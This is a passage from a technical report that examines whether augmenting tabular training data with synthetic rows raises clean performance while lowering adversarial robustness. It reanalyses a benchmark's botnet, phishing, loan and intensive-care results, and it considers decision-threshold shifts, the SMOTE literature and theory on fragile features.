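The botnet results are the benchmark's best example of augmentation raising clean performance while lowering robustness. The test set has about 55,000 connections, and the unrounded scores on Simonetto and colleagues' leaderboard are consistent with 407 of them being botnet connections. By these counts, the RLN network trained on real rows caught 398 and raised 88 false alarms. With synthetic rows from TableGAN, it caught 397 and raised 54, leaving investigators 34 fewer false alarms to check. Under attack, however, it caught only about 331, compared with about 383 without the synthetic rows.

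With WGAN augmentation, VIME's robust recall nearly halved, while its clean performance hardly changed. The augmented network caught one more botnet connection and raised one fewer false alarm, but its AUC fell by 0.010. With CutMix, VIME's recall and MCC stayed the same and its AUC rose slightly. Its robust recall fell by 0.058, only a little more than the 0.049 by which the baseline's score varied between attack runs.

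TabTransformer with GOGGLE shows a clearer improvement in one way, because both recall and MCC rose. But AUC did not, so the network may not have become better at distinguishing the two groups of patients.

RLN had almost the same clean performance on botnet traffic with TableGAN and WGAN augmentation (MCC of 0.926 and 0.925), but its robust recall was 0.814 with one and 0.950 with the other. Someone choosing between the two GANs on clean results would have no reason to avoid the one that gave lower robustness.

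The better network's robustness is doubtful, since the plain RLN network's 0.940 does not hold up under a longer search, as the previous section described. Among augmented networks, Simonetto and colleagues ran longer attacks only on those that had been adversarially trained, so nobody knows whether the gap between 0.814 and 0.950 would grow, shrink or vanish under a longer attack. Training on TableGAN rows may only make a weak network fail somewhat sooner.

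The cases where augmentation helped need similar caution. TabNet's jump from 0.000 to 0.953 is the largest in the table, and the attack failed on every connection the network had caught. But TabNet was erratic on this dataset, and caught no botnet traffic with CTGAN, CutMix or TVAE. One run is not enough to tell whether the improvement came from the synthetic rows or from chance in training.

RLN with TVAE on intensive-care data is the mildest of the three cases. Recall rose by 0.027 but robust recall by only 0.012, so the share of correctly flagged patients whom the network still flagged after the attack fell from 79% without synthetic rows to 77% with them. AUC and MCC also fell slightly, so clean performance was better only by recall.

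### How often does it happen?

Simonetto and colleagues did not count how often a gain in clean performance came with a loss of robustness, so the tally below was made for this report. It compares each of the 115 augmented networks with the same design trained only on real rows, and counts any change in the third decimal as a rise or a fall.

| Clean measure that rose | Networks | Robust recall fell | Robust recall rose | No change |
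| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 39 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| MCC | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| AUC | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

When clean recall, which the benchmark calls accuracy, rose, robustness usually rose too. Of the 39 networks whose clean recall rose, only 9 became less robust. Eight of the 39 are collapsed models, which flag nearly everything. Without them, 8 networks became less robust and 20 became more robust. Among the 66 networks whose clean recall fell, robust recall fell in 45 and rose in 16.

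Most of the nine losses are small, and only three exceed 0.05: VIME with WGAN on botnet traffic, and TabTransformer with GOGGLE and with WGAN on intensive-care data. Two of the nine, both TabTransformers on loans, may not belong on the list, because their recall rose in the published robustness results but fell in the separate table of clean results. The two tables differ slightly, probably because the attack ran on a sample of the test rows.

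Measured by MCC, the result reverses, and 15 of the 19 networks that improved became less robust. (The count would be 14 if the lower baseline for STG on intensive-care data were correct.) This apparent trade-off, which the correlations did not show, may partly reflect lower recall before the attack, which fell in 13 of the 15. A model that catches fewer rows before the attack has fewer left to catch after it. For example, CutMix raised STG's MCC on intensive-care data from 0.361 to 0.414 because the model raised far fewer false alarms, but its recall fell from 0.776 to 0.567. Robust recall fell from 0.638 to 0.385, and most of that drop matches the drop in recall.

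Lower recall explains only part of the result, because the attack also overturned a larger share of STG's correct flags, 32% compared with 18%. The same was true of 13 of the 15 networks. A stricter decision threshold could cause both the lower recall and the larger share of overturned flags, so the next section examines thresholds before attributing either effect to the synthetic rows.

AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose in only six of the 115 networks, by at most 0.004, and fell in 106. On phishing URLs, none of the 30 augmented networks improved in AUC or MCC. No network on any dataset improved in recall, MCC and AUC together. Because augmentation seldom worked by the usual measures, the benchmark is poorly suited to studying what happens when it works well. People don't expect augmentation to help most with balanced data, large datasets and a hundred synthetic rows for every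 real one, although the botnet and intensive-care data do have rare classes.

Eighteen of the augmented networks, fourteen of them TabNets, collapsed or came close, with an MCC below 0.05. To investigate one group of failures, Simonetto and colleagues compared the loan rows that WGAN generated with those from CTGAN and TableGAN. They found nothing unusual about the WGAN rows, and a detector could not tell them from TableGAN's. The other four designs trained normally on the same WGAN rows, so the cause probably lies in how TabNet trains.

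### Does the choice of augmentation matter?

Setting the 18 collapsed networks aside leaves 97. Sorted by augmentation, they show a clearer pattern than the pooled correlations do:

| Augmentation | Networks | MCC rose | Robust recall rose | Robust recall fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTGAN | 14 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| TVAE | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| WGAN | 19 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| TableGAN | 18 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
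| GOGGLE | 13 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| CutMix | 17 | 5 | 2 | 13 |

With standard training, CutMix lowered robust recall in 13 of 17 networks, making it the most frequently harmful of the six augmentations. Simonetto and colleagues nevertheless name it the best augmentation for robust performance in the conclusions of their benchmark, because it was most often the best choice with adversarial training. Someone who follows that recommendation without adversarial training may well end up with a less robust model.

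CTGAN, by contrast, raised robust recall in most networks but never raised MCC. Simonetto and colleagues call it the best augmentation for clean performance in all use cases, which is true only if clean performance is measured by recall.

The pattern was most consistent on phishing URLs. CTGAN and WGAN increased robust recall for TabTransformer, RLN, VIME and STG, while CutMix and TableGAN reduced it. TabTransformer's robust recall ranged from 0.018 with CutMix to 0.253 with CTGAN, although its MCC was nearly the same with both (0.862 and 0.866). Finding the same direction of change in four different designs is better evidence than comparing any single pair of networks, because chance variation in training is unlikely to affect all four in the same way. TabNet was the exception, as all six augmentations raised its robust recall from 0.110 to at least 0.878 but lowered its MCC from 0.892 to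 0.735 or less.

The ranking doesn't carry over to other data. On intensive-care data, CTGAN cut RLN's robust recall from 0.609 to 0.472, more than any other augmentation did. WGAN helped every phishing network but hurt VIME on botnet traffic and four of the five networks on loans. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the effect of augmentation depends on the task, and these results support that conclusion.

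### Has anyone repeated it?

No one seems to have independently replicated these results on tables. The nearest recent work is on intrusion detection. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that augmentation with rows from a generative adversarial network made models far more robust. Every model lost all of its performance on adversarial samples without the augmentation, but nearly every model did at least as well on those samples as on clean data once the full augmentation was used.

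This does not contradict the benchmark, because the same kind of generator produced both the additional training rows and the adversarial samples, so the models trained on rows much like those in the test. An attacker who searches for a particular model's weak points poses a different problem. Some results also look odd for a test of robustness. On one class of intrusions, a simple neural network did so much better under "attack" than on clean data that its measured performance loss was −337.5%. The paper treats the more moderate scores of its TabTransformer as the better sign of real robustness, and attributes extreme scores to memorising the generator's output.

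### The same question for images

Researchers in image recognition ran into this problem earlier. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2020), in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared three kinds of augmentation:

- Classical augmentation flips, crops and rotates a picture slightly or changes its colours.
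- Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog".
- GAN augmentation adds pictures from a generative adversarial network that produces images of a requested class.

They varied the probability of augmenting a training image from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained three networks from different random starts at each setting. They then attacked each network with four versions of projected gradient descent, combining two perturbation budgets with either 10 or 100 steps.

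Classical augmentation reduced clean errors the most, to 5.39% at best. Mixup reduced them less, and GAN-generated images made almost no difference. Mixup increased the error rate under all four attacks, and networks trained with classical or GAN augmentation made far fewer errors under attack than those trained with Mixup. With 100 attack steps, networks trained with classical augmentation also made somewhat more errors as the augmentation probability rose. The gaps narrowed under the stronger attacks because all of the networks did badly.

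Mixup raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness across several training runs and a range of settings. This is firmer evidence than the tabular benchmark's single networks provide, but it covers only one architecture and one set of images. It also isn't evidence about tabular CutMix or SMOTE in particular, because those methods combine rows of the same class, whereas Mixup blends examples of different classes and their labels.

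Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also checked how stable the predictions were around each test image. They drew 1,000 random points at a fixed distance from the image and counted how often the predicted class changed. It changed more often with frequent Mixup than with the other augmentations. This fits the results under attack, although random perturbations can't replace an attack, for the reasons given in the first section.

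They also argue that augmentation need not help. Suppose a model is too limited to classify every training example correctly. If augmentation happens to add many examples around one it gets wrong, training will shift the decision boundary to fit that region. The model may then make more errors elsewhere, on both clean and attacked inputs.

In a later, more optimistic study, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue that the effect depends on whether the augmented examples cover the immediate surroundings of the originals. They reason that a small change to the input has roughly the same effect on the output as some small change to the network's weights, so training that keeps the loss low all around each example also keeps it low when the weights shift a little. Such a solution is called a flat minimum, and flatter minima come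 with a better guarantee on data that differ from the training data.

To check this, Yoo and Yoon measured how far augmented images lie from the originals in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture with the original, produces many images close to the original. RandAugment and PixMix produce few, and StyleAug and DeepAug almost none. Yoo and Yoon report that augmentations with dense coverage near the original tend to improve robustness across corrupted images, attacks and new domains, while those that rarely help leave that region empty.

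The theory is weaker for attacks than for ordinary changes in the data. Its flatness theorem says that the sharpest perfect solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the sharpest one without it, which allows for no improvement at all. The final guarantee also includes a penalty for the difference between the training data and the test data:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{T}) = \sup_A \big|P_{\mathcal{D}}(A) - P_{\mathcal{T}}(A)\big|$$

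Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the training data, $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of the test data, and $A$ ranges over all sets of possible inputs. An attacker who moves inputs to regions where real inputs rarely occur can push this term close to 1. The guarantee then allows an error rate of up to 100%.

Even so, the idea suggests measuring how far augmented rows are from real ones, which would be easy to do on tables. A tabular CutMix row takes half of its values from another row, and a difference in a single yes-or-no column exceeds the attack budget, so few CutMix rows can be within that budget of either parent row. If coverage near real rows is what matters, this would fit CutMix's poor results under standard training. It would not explain CTGAN's better results, since CTGAN doesn't start from any particular row and there is no obvious reason its rows would be closer to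 real ones. The benchmark doesn't include these distances for any of its six augmentations.

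## Is the clean gain real, or has the decision threshold moved?

The decision threshold has moved in many of the augmented networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested. Their robustness results report clean and robust "accuracy", but both numbers are recall on the attacked class. A model can raise both by assigning more rows to that class, even if it is no better at telling the two classes apart.

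### An accuracy that is really recall

Simonetto and colleagues also published a table of clean results with separate columns for recall and accuracy. The "ID accuracy" in their robustness results (ID stands for in-distribution) matches the recall column:

| Network, data and augmentation | "ID accuracy" | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STG, botnet, TVAE (adversarial training) | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.436 |
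| TabNet, phishing, CTGAN | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.699 |
| VIME, loans, CTGAN | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.571 |
| STG, loans, CutMix | 0.352 | 0.347 | 0.766 |
| VIME, intensive care, CTGAN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The two agree to within about 0.02 for every network. On the public leaderboard, which gives more decimals, the STG network in the first row has 0.982801 for both. The label is defensible, because the attack only alters rows of the attacked class, and accuracy on those rows alone is the same as recall. But it is easy to misread, which matters for the benchmark's conclusion that CTGAN is the best augmentation for clean performance.

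With CTGAN rows, VIME's recall on the loan data rose from 0.671 to 0.766, but its accuracy fell from 0.645 to 0.571 and its AUC from 0.714 to 0.706. About 201 of every 1,000 loans go bad. The augmented network catches 19 more of these than the original but also rejects 93 more good borrowers. The AUCs suggest that a lender could have done at least as well by keeping the original network and lowering its threshold.

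CTGAN with standard training shows the same pattern on the other data. Recall rose in 13 of the 20 networks, AUC in two and accuracy in one. The network whose accuracy rose was a TabNet that approved nearly every loan, which is enough for an accuracy of 0.785 when four in five borrowers repay.

### A model that learns nothing and looks more robust

Suppose a model gives every row a score. The scores of attacked-class rows follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Those of the other rows follow the same curve around −1. The attacker can lower any attacked-class score by 1, and the model flags every row that scores above a threshold $t$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative standard normal distribution,

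$$\text{recall} = \Phi(1-t), \qquad \text{robust recall} = \Phi(-t), \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \Phi(-1-t)$$

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0 raises recall from 0.69 to 0.84, robust recall from 0.31 to 0.50, and the false positive rate from 0.07 to 0.16. The model is unchanged, so its scores are the same, its AUC is still 0.92, and the attack moves each score just as far.

Synthetic rows can cause such a move by changing how common the attacked class is in the training data. If that share is $\pi$, a model that estimates probabilities correctly for its training data follows Bayes' rule:

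$$\log\frac{P(\text{attacked}\mid s)}{P(\text{other}\mid s)} = 2s + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The usual rule is to flag a row when the attacked class is the more probable one, so that the right-hand side is positive. That puts the threshold at $t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. If 12% of the real rows belong to the attacked class, training on them alone gives a threshold of 1. Adding synthetic rows of that class lowers it:

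| Attacked class in training data | Threshold | Recall | Robust recall | False positive rate | Correct flags overturned by the attack | MCC on real rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 68% | 0.57 |
| 27% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 55% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 41% | 0.52 |
| 88% | −1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 14% | 0.31 |

A stricter threshold could also explain the apparent trade-off with MCC in the previous section. As the threshold in the table rises from 0 to 0.5, MCC rises, recall and robust recall fall, and the attack overturns a larger share of the correct flags, as happened in most of the networks behind that trade-off. Raising the threshold can produce this pattern even if the scores' sensitivity to an attack stays the same.

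The generators produced different shares of bad loans. Simonetto and colleagues compared the loan rows from WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN, and the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between two generators' label columns was 0.289. For a yes-or-no column, this statistic equals the difference in shares, so one generator's rows contained 29 percentage points more bad loans than another's. Synthetic rows make up half of each batch, so the share in training could differ by about 14 points.

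The loan networks probably correct for class imbalance already, because they catch about two thirds of the bad loans without any synthetic rows. With an AUC near 0.71 and 20% bad loans, an uncorrected model with normally distributed scores would catch less than a tenth of them. If the networks do correct for imbalance, the share of bad loans among the synthetic rows could move the already corrected threshold in either direction.

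### How much of the change in robustness is the threshold?

On clean loan data, the STG models trained without synthetic rows, with CTGAN and with CutMix behave like one network with three different decision thresholds. Their AUCs are nearly the same (0.709, 0.705 and 0.707), but their recall is 0.660, 0.841 and 0.347, and the false positive rates implied by their precision are 0.36, 0.58 and 0.13.

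Their robust recall is 0.536, 0.595 and 0.222, so CTGAN seems to help and CutMix to hurt. The bell-curve model gives a rough way to remove the effect of the threshold. Let $r$ and $\rho$ be the recall and robust recall of the network without synthetic rows, and $r'$ the recall of the augmented one. If the attack pushes scores equally far in both, then robust recall after augmentation should be

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(r') - [\Phi^{-1}(r) - \Phi^{-1}(\rho)]\big)$$

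The term in square brackets is the distance, in standard deviations, by which the attack moves the scores. Applied to some of the networks from the previous section, the formula gives these estimates:

| Network, data and augmentation | Recall | Robust recall without augmentation | Expected from the threshold alone | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STG, loans, CutMix | 0.664 → 0.352 | 0.536 | 0.24 | 0.222 |
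| STG, intensive care, CutMix | 0.776 → 0.567 | 0.638 | 0.41 | 0.385 |
| STG, loans, CTGAN | 0.664 → 0.833 | 0.536 | 0.74 | 0.595 |
| TabTransformer, intensive care, GOGGLE | 0.755 → 0.786 | 0.459 | 0.50 | 0.383 |
| RLN, botnet, TableGAN | 0.978 → 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.93 | 0.814 |
| TabTransformer, phishing, CutMix | 0.936 → 0.904 | 0.089 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| TabTransformer, phishing, CTGAN | 0.936 → 0.942 | 0.089 | 0.10 | 0.253 |

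A shift in the decision threshold explains nearly all of the harm that CutMix seems to do to STG. CTGAN probably makes STG less robust, although it appears to make it more robust. If CTGAN had only moved the threshold, STG's robust recall would have been about 0.74, but it was 0.595.

A threshold shift alone does not explain the other four rows. GOGGLE and TableGAN lowered robust recall when the shift should have raised it or left it almost unchanged. On phishing URLs, CutMix hurt the TabTransformer and CTGAN helped it, both by more than a shift can explain. So the better examples of harm in the previous section still hold, as does at least one example of help.

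These estimates are crude because real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, and a real attack moves some rows much further than others. A gap of 0.02 is therefore too small to be meaningful. A proper comparison would set both models to the same false positive rate and attack them again.

### Collapsed models at the top of the ranking

If the threshold keeps falling, the model ends up flagging every case. VIME with CTGAN reached that point on the intensive-care data, where it predicts death for every patient. Its clean and robust recall, the two numbers in the robustness results, are therefore both a perfect 1.0. But its accuracy is 0.09, because 9% of the patients died, and its AUC is 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

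Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models out of their main figures, but their leaderboard includes some models that are not much better. In a 2024 snapshot sorted by robust recall on botnet traffic, the first STG network listed has a precision of 0.013, so an investigator would have to check about 79 alarms to find one botnet connection.

Most of the collapsed networks still rank rows well but have a badly placed threshold. Of the 18 augmented networks with standard training that collapsed or came close, 16 had an AUC within 0.06 of the same design trained without synthetic rows. With CTGAN on botnet traffic, VIME flags every connection and TabNet flags none, yet their AUCs are 0.972 and 0.986. Choosing a new threshold on validation data would probably make both usable again. Their robustness at that new threshold is unknown, because their current robust recalls of 1 and 0, respectively,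 only reflect where the threshold is now.

Partial collapses are easier to miss. On phishing URLs, CTGAN augmentation raised TabNet's robust recall from 0.110 to 0.948, but the model now flags about 60% of legitimate URLs, up from 5%. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 70%, where random guessing would get 50%. A shift in the threshold doesn't fully explain TabNet's gains on this dataset, though. With TableGAN, it flags 18% of legitimate URLs, and the attack overturns only 2% of its correct flags. This model seems much harder to attack, but it ranks URLs less well, with an AUC of 0.938 instead of 0.986.

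### Does SMOTE improve the ranking?

Augmentation seldom raised AUC in the benchmark, and the much larger literature on SMOTE gives a similar answer for strong models. Intharah and colleagues ran six learning methods on 106 datasets, with and without SMOTE, and compared the 636 pairs on several measures:

| Measure | Depends on the threshold | Pairs in which SMOTE was better |
| --- | --- | --- |
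| G-mean | yes | 83.5% |
| F1 | yes | 61.8% |
| AUC | no | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | no | 34.3% |

G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of other rows that the model correctly does not flag. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it puts more weight on false alarms when the attacked class is rare. As Intharah and colleagues point out, balanced training data put the threshold halfway between two equal bell curves, which is where G-mean is highest. In the worked model above, raising the attacked class's share of the training data from 12% to 50% raises G-mean from 0.70 to 0.84 without changing the model's scores.

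Tuning the decision threshold can produce this gain without any synthetic rows. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning it on the training data beat SMOTE by about 0.04 in G-mean. SMOTE also made the predicted probabilities worse in 470 of the 636 pairs, as measured by the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities). It even lowered the AUC of the pretrained TabPFN-3.5, by a median of 0.017.

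The benchmark by Liu and Luo fits the same explanation. On tasks with two classes, XGBoost alone had an average G-mean of 67.2 out of 100 and an average F1 of 60.9. Methods that add or remove rows had a higher average G-mean, 77.0, but almost the same average F1, 60.8. Methods that change the loss or the class weights instead did better on both measures, with a G-mean of 82.5 and an F1 of 68.4. On tasks with more than two classes, SMOTE had the highest F1, but it beat XGBoost alone by only 1.2 points.

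Some evidence from weaker models suggests that the gain can be real. Intharah and colleagues describe a study by Kovács of 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. Moving the decision threshold doesn't change AUC, so it can't explain these gains. However, the study included no strong ensemble, and Elor and Averbuch-Elor later found that balancing helped weak learners but not strong ones. I therefore find a ranking gain from SMOTE believable for a simple model, but for boosted trees I would want to see the AUC first.

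Some published gains come from running SMOTE on the whole dataset before splitting it, a mistake that puts rows interpolated from test rows into the training data. Intharah and colleagues examined the full texts of 110 applied papers and found this error in 46. They also cite a re-examination of more than 20 studies on preterm birth, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the data were split correctly.

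### Gains on small tables

Augmentation has a better record when real rows are scarce, but Margeloiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *TabEBM* that even then, existing generators usually made classifiers worse than training on the real rows alone. Six classifiers trained on 20 real rows from one dataset averaged 28.1% balanced accuracy (the mean recall over all classes). Adding 500 synthetic rows from CTGAN lowered the average to 22.0%, and adding 500 from TVAE lowered it to 21.2%. The synthetic rows had the same class shares as the real ones, so a shift in class balance can't explain the loss.

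Their own method, TabEBM, uses the pretrained network TabPFN to build a separate generator for each class. Adding its synthetic data gave higher balanced accuracy than training on real data alone, with the largest gains on the smallest samples. Balanced accuracy depends on the decision threshold, so part of this gain could come from a shift in the threshold, like SMOTE's gain in G-mean.

More recent work selects which generated rows to add instead of adding them all. *Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TAP, which takes a real row, keeps some of its columns, and has a diffusion model fill in the rest. A filter rejects invalid rows, and TAP adds a batch only if TabPFN's estimated error falls enough on real rows held out from the training data. In tests on very small samples, TAP improved results in every run with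 the filter but in only 57% of runs without it.

Zhang and colleagues added 500 synthetic rows to between 20 and 500 real ones. Averaged over five classification datasets and six classifiers, accuracy changed by this many percentage points compared with real data alone:

| Real rows | TAP | SMOTE | CTGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +4.5 | −0.7 | −5.2 |
| 50 | +5.8 | +1.0 | −8.2 |
| 100 | +3.7 | +0.9 | −6.8 |
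| 200 | +2.1 | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| 500 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −2.4 |

TAP was better than real data alone in 24 of the 25 combinations of dataset and size, SMOTE in 16 and CTGAN in none. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, but Zhang and colleagues included two datasets on which the models predict a number, so there is no threshold to move. TAP reduced the error in all ten of those comparisons, so at least some of its benefit is real. CTGAN increased the error in all ten.

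For somewhat larger tables, the best evidence comes from *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which used only measures that don't depend on a threshold. It scored classification by AUC and numeric prediction by R² (the share of variance the model explains). The study added 2,500 synthetic rows to 14 datasets with 259 to 10,535 training rows. Its generator, DiffICL, raised the average score of four learning methods by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 100, about as much as the results varied between runs. Every other generator that ran on all 14 datasets lowered the average score. CTGAN lowered XGBoost's score by 3.4 points and an ordinary neural network's by 4.9.

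Unlike those generators, DiffICL was pretrained on more than 800 other real tables. When Han and colleagues trained the same design on the target table alone, augmentation lowered the score for all four learning methods. This makes sense, because a generator trained only on the target table's rows can't add information from outside them. It can still help a model by imposing a useful assumption, such as SMOTE's assumption that rows between two neighbours share their label, but it can also easily introduce errors.

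Judging by these studies, augmentation should bring little or no gain under the conditions Simonetto and colleagues tested. The smallest table in their augmentation tests has 11,430 rows, and they fitted every generator to the table it was meant to extend. Augmentation is more likely to improve the ranking on tables with a few dozen or a few hundred rows, but the benchmark has no attack results for tables of that size.

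## Can more data make a model rely on fragile features?

In theory, it can. A model trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. If such a pattern is too weak to learn from a few rows, a larger training set makes the model both more accurate and easier to fool. But more data can also have the opposite effect, and most of the theory assumes fresh real rows rather than synthetic ones.

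### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each row has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of rows and $-y$ in the rest. The other features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. The example here uses 100 weak features and $\eta = 0.3$.

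The sign of a single weak feature gives the right label only 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has the same mean, 0.3$y$, and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Its accuracy is

$$\Phi(0.3/0.1) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%$$

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can change the mean of each weak feature from 0.3$y$ to −0.3$y$, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Their average then gives the right label only $\Phi(-3) \approx 0.1\%$ of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a shift of 0.6 reduces a 1 to 0.4. A model that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

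Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under this attack. A model with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% accuracy under attack, and a model with 99% can have at most 19%. The factor of 19 is the ratio of the 95% of rows where the strong feature is right to the 5% where it is wrong. To classify those 5% correctly, the model has to let the weak features overrule the strong one, and the attacker can then trigger the same override in the other 95%.

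### How many rows does the switch take?

The proof applies to every classifier, regardless of how it was trained or on how many rows, so it doesn't show that more rows make a model less robust. To see the effect of sample size, suppose a learner weights each weak feature by the average of $y$ times that feature over $n$ training rows. The expected weight is 0.3, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With five rows, the standard error is 0.45 and a quarter of the weights have the wrong sign.

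| Training rows | Weights with the wrong sign | Accuracy of the weighted weak features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | about 80% |
| 5 | 25% | about 95% |
| 10 | 17% | about 98% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 99.9% |

The strong feature alone is the better predictor with fewer than five training rows, but the weak features are better with more than five. A learner that picks whichever rule does best on held-out rows will then switch to the weak features, which raises clean accuracy by up to five percentage points but lowers accuracy under attack from 95% to below 1%.

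Five rows is very few, but the number needed grows with the number of weak features. With $d$ weak features, each with a mean of $3/\sqrt{d}$, and $n$ rows, the accuracy is roughly $\Phi\big(9/\sqrt{9 + d/n}\big)$. It passes 95% at about one row for every 21 weak features, so with 10,000 weak features, the switch comes at about 480 rows.

All of the benchmark's tables are well past that point. Even the malware data, which have by far the most columns, have more than one row for every two columns. If real columns behaved like the ones in this example, the networks would have learned to exploit the weak ones from the real rows alone. Extra rows could still matter for signals that occur only in rare rows, such as a pattern found in one botnet connection in a hundred. The botnet training data contain only about a thousand botnet connections, so that pattern would appear about ten times.

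### More rows can also remove fragile weights

Tsipras and colleagues point out that a small dataset can produce fragile features from noise. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by about 8, and a model will use a chance imbalance like that as if it were predictive.

In a variant of this example, 100 useless features with a mean of zero replace the 100 weak ones, and the attacker can't change the strong feature. Each feature's weight is still its average product with $y$. With 100 rows, the strong feature gets a weight of about 0.9, and each useless one gets a weight of around 0.08 with a random sign. Shifting all of the useless features by 0.6 moves the score by 0.6 × 100 × 0.08 = 4.8, which easily outweighs the strong feature. With 10,000 rows, the useless weights shrink to around 0.008, and the same attack moves the score by only 0.48. Clean accuracy rises from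 about 78% to 95%, and accuracy under attack rises from nearly zero to 95%.

The effect of more data therefore depends on whether the columns that an attacker can change carry real signal. With a bigger sample, the model learns to use those columns if they do and to ignore them if they don't.

### Fragile columns in phishing and credit data

Some columns in Simonetto and colleagues' phishing table describe the address itself, such as its length or counts of characters and substrings like "www", "&" or "$". Others come from outside services, such as the site's page rank and whether Google has indexed it. A phisher can pick a shorter address in a minute, but giving a new site a high page rank takes much longer. If thirty character counts each weakly predict phishing, a model trained on enough rows can combine them into a good detector, but a phisher can defeat it by rewriting the address.

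In credit data, a past default is a strong predictor that a borrower can't remove. The number of open accounts is a weaker predictor, but the borrower can change it, as borrower A did in the first section.

With tables, unlike images, we can tell before training how fragile some features are. A column the attacker can't change is robust, however weakly it predicts. A yes-or-no column is also robust under the benchmark's standard perturbation budget, which is too small to flip its value.

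The example could apply to the numeric columns, but its effect there depends on their scale. Tsipras and colleagues limit the change to each feature separately, while the benchmark limits the L2 norm of the whole change. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over 100 columns that run from 0 to 1 allows a change of 0.05 in each. If each column's standard deviation is 0.3, this is a sixth of a standard deviation, and the average of the weak features would still be right 91% of the time. If it is 0.1, the change is half a standard deviation, and accuracy would fall to 2%. Columns with a few extreme values, which are likely in URL lengths, are more vulnerable because their standard deviation is small compared with their range.

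### Do trained models use such features?

Image classifiers do. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, first defined the terms. A feature $f$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

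In the example above, an attack reduces the strong feature's usefulness from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of the weak features' average from 0.95 to −0.95. Standard training still gives the average more weight because it optimizes only for usefulness on clean data.

They then tested whether fragile features alone are enough to train a classifier on CIFAR-10. They chose a new class for each training image and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. An altered image might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

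When the new classes were chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. A little information from robust features can leak into this version. A stricter version replaced each class with a fixed other class, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

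Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect with a linear model that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. They ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained on only the most correlated ones. As they added weaker pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is close to what the theory predicts, but they added features rather than training examples.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes successful attacks that use fragile features from those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, which it calls adversarial bugs. Fragile features are part of the data, so adding rows makes them easier to learn. There is no general reason for more rows to enlarge a blind spot, because it comes from how one network happened to fit the data.

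The benchmark's results without augmentation suggest that some weaknesses in tabular networks are not necessary for high accuracy. On botnet traffic, TabNet's recall fell to zero under attack, while TabTransformer, which had nearly the same clean recall, lost none. TabNet may have a blind spot, or it may rely on fragile columns that TabTransformer doesn't rely on. In either case, a network can detect botnet traffic about as well without that weakness.

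### What the theory of sample size covers

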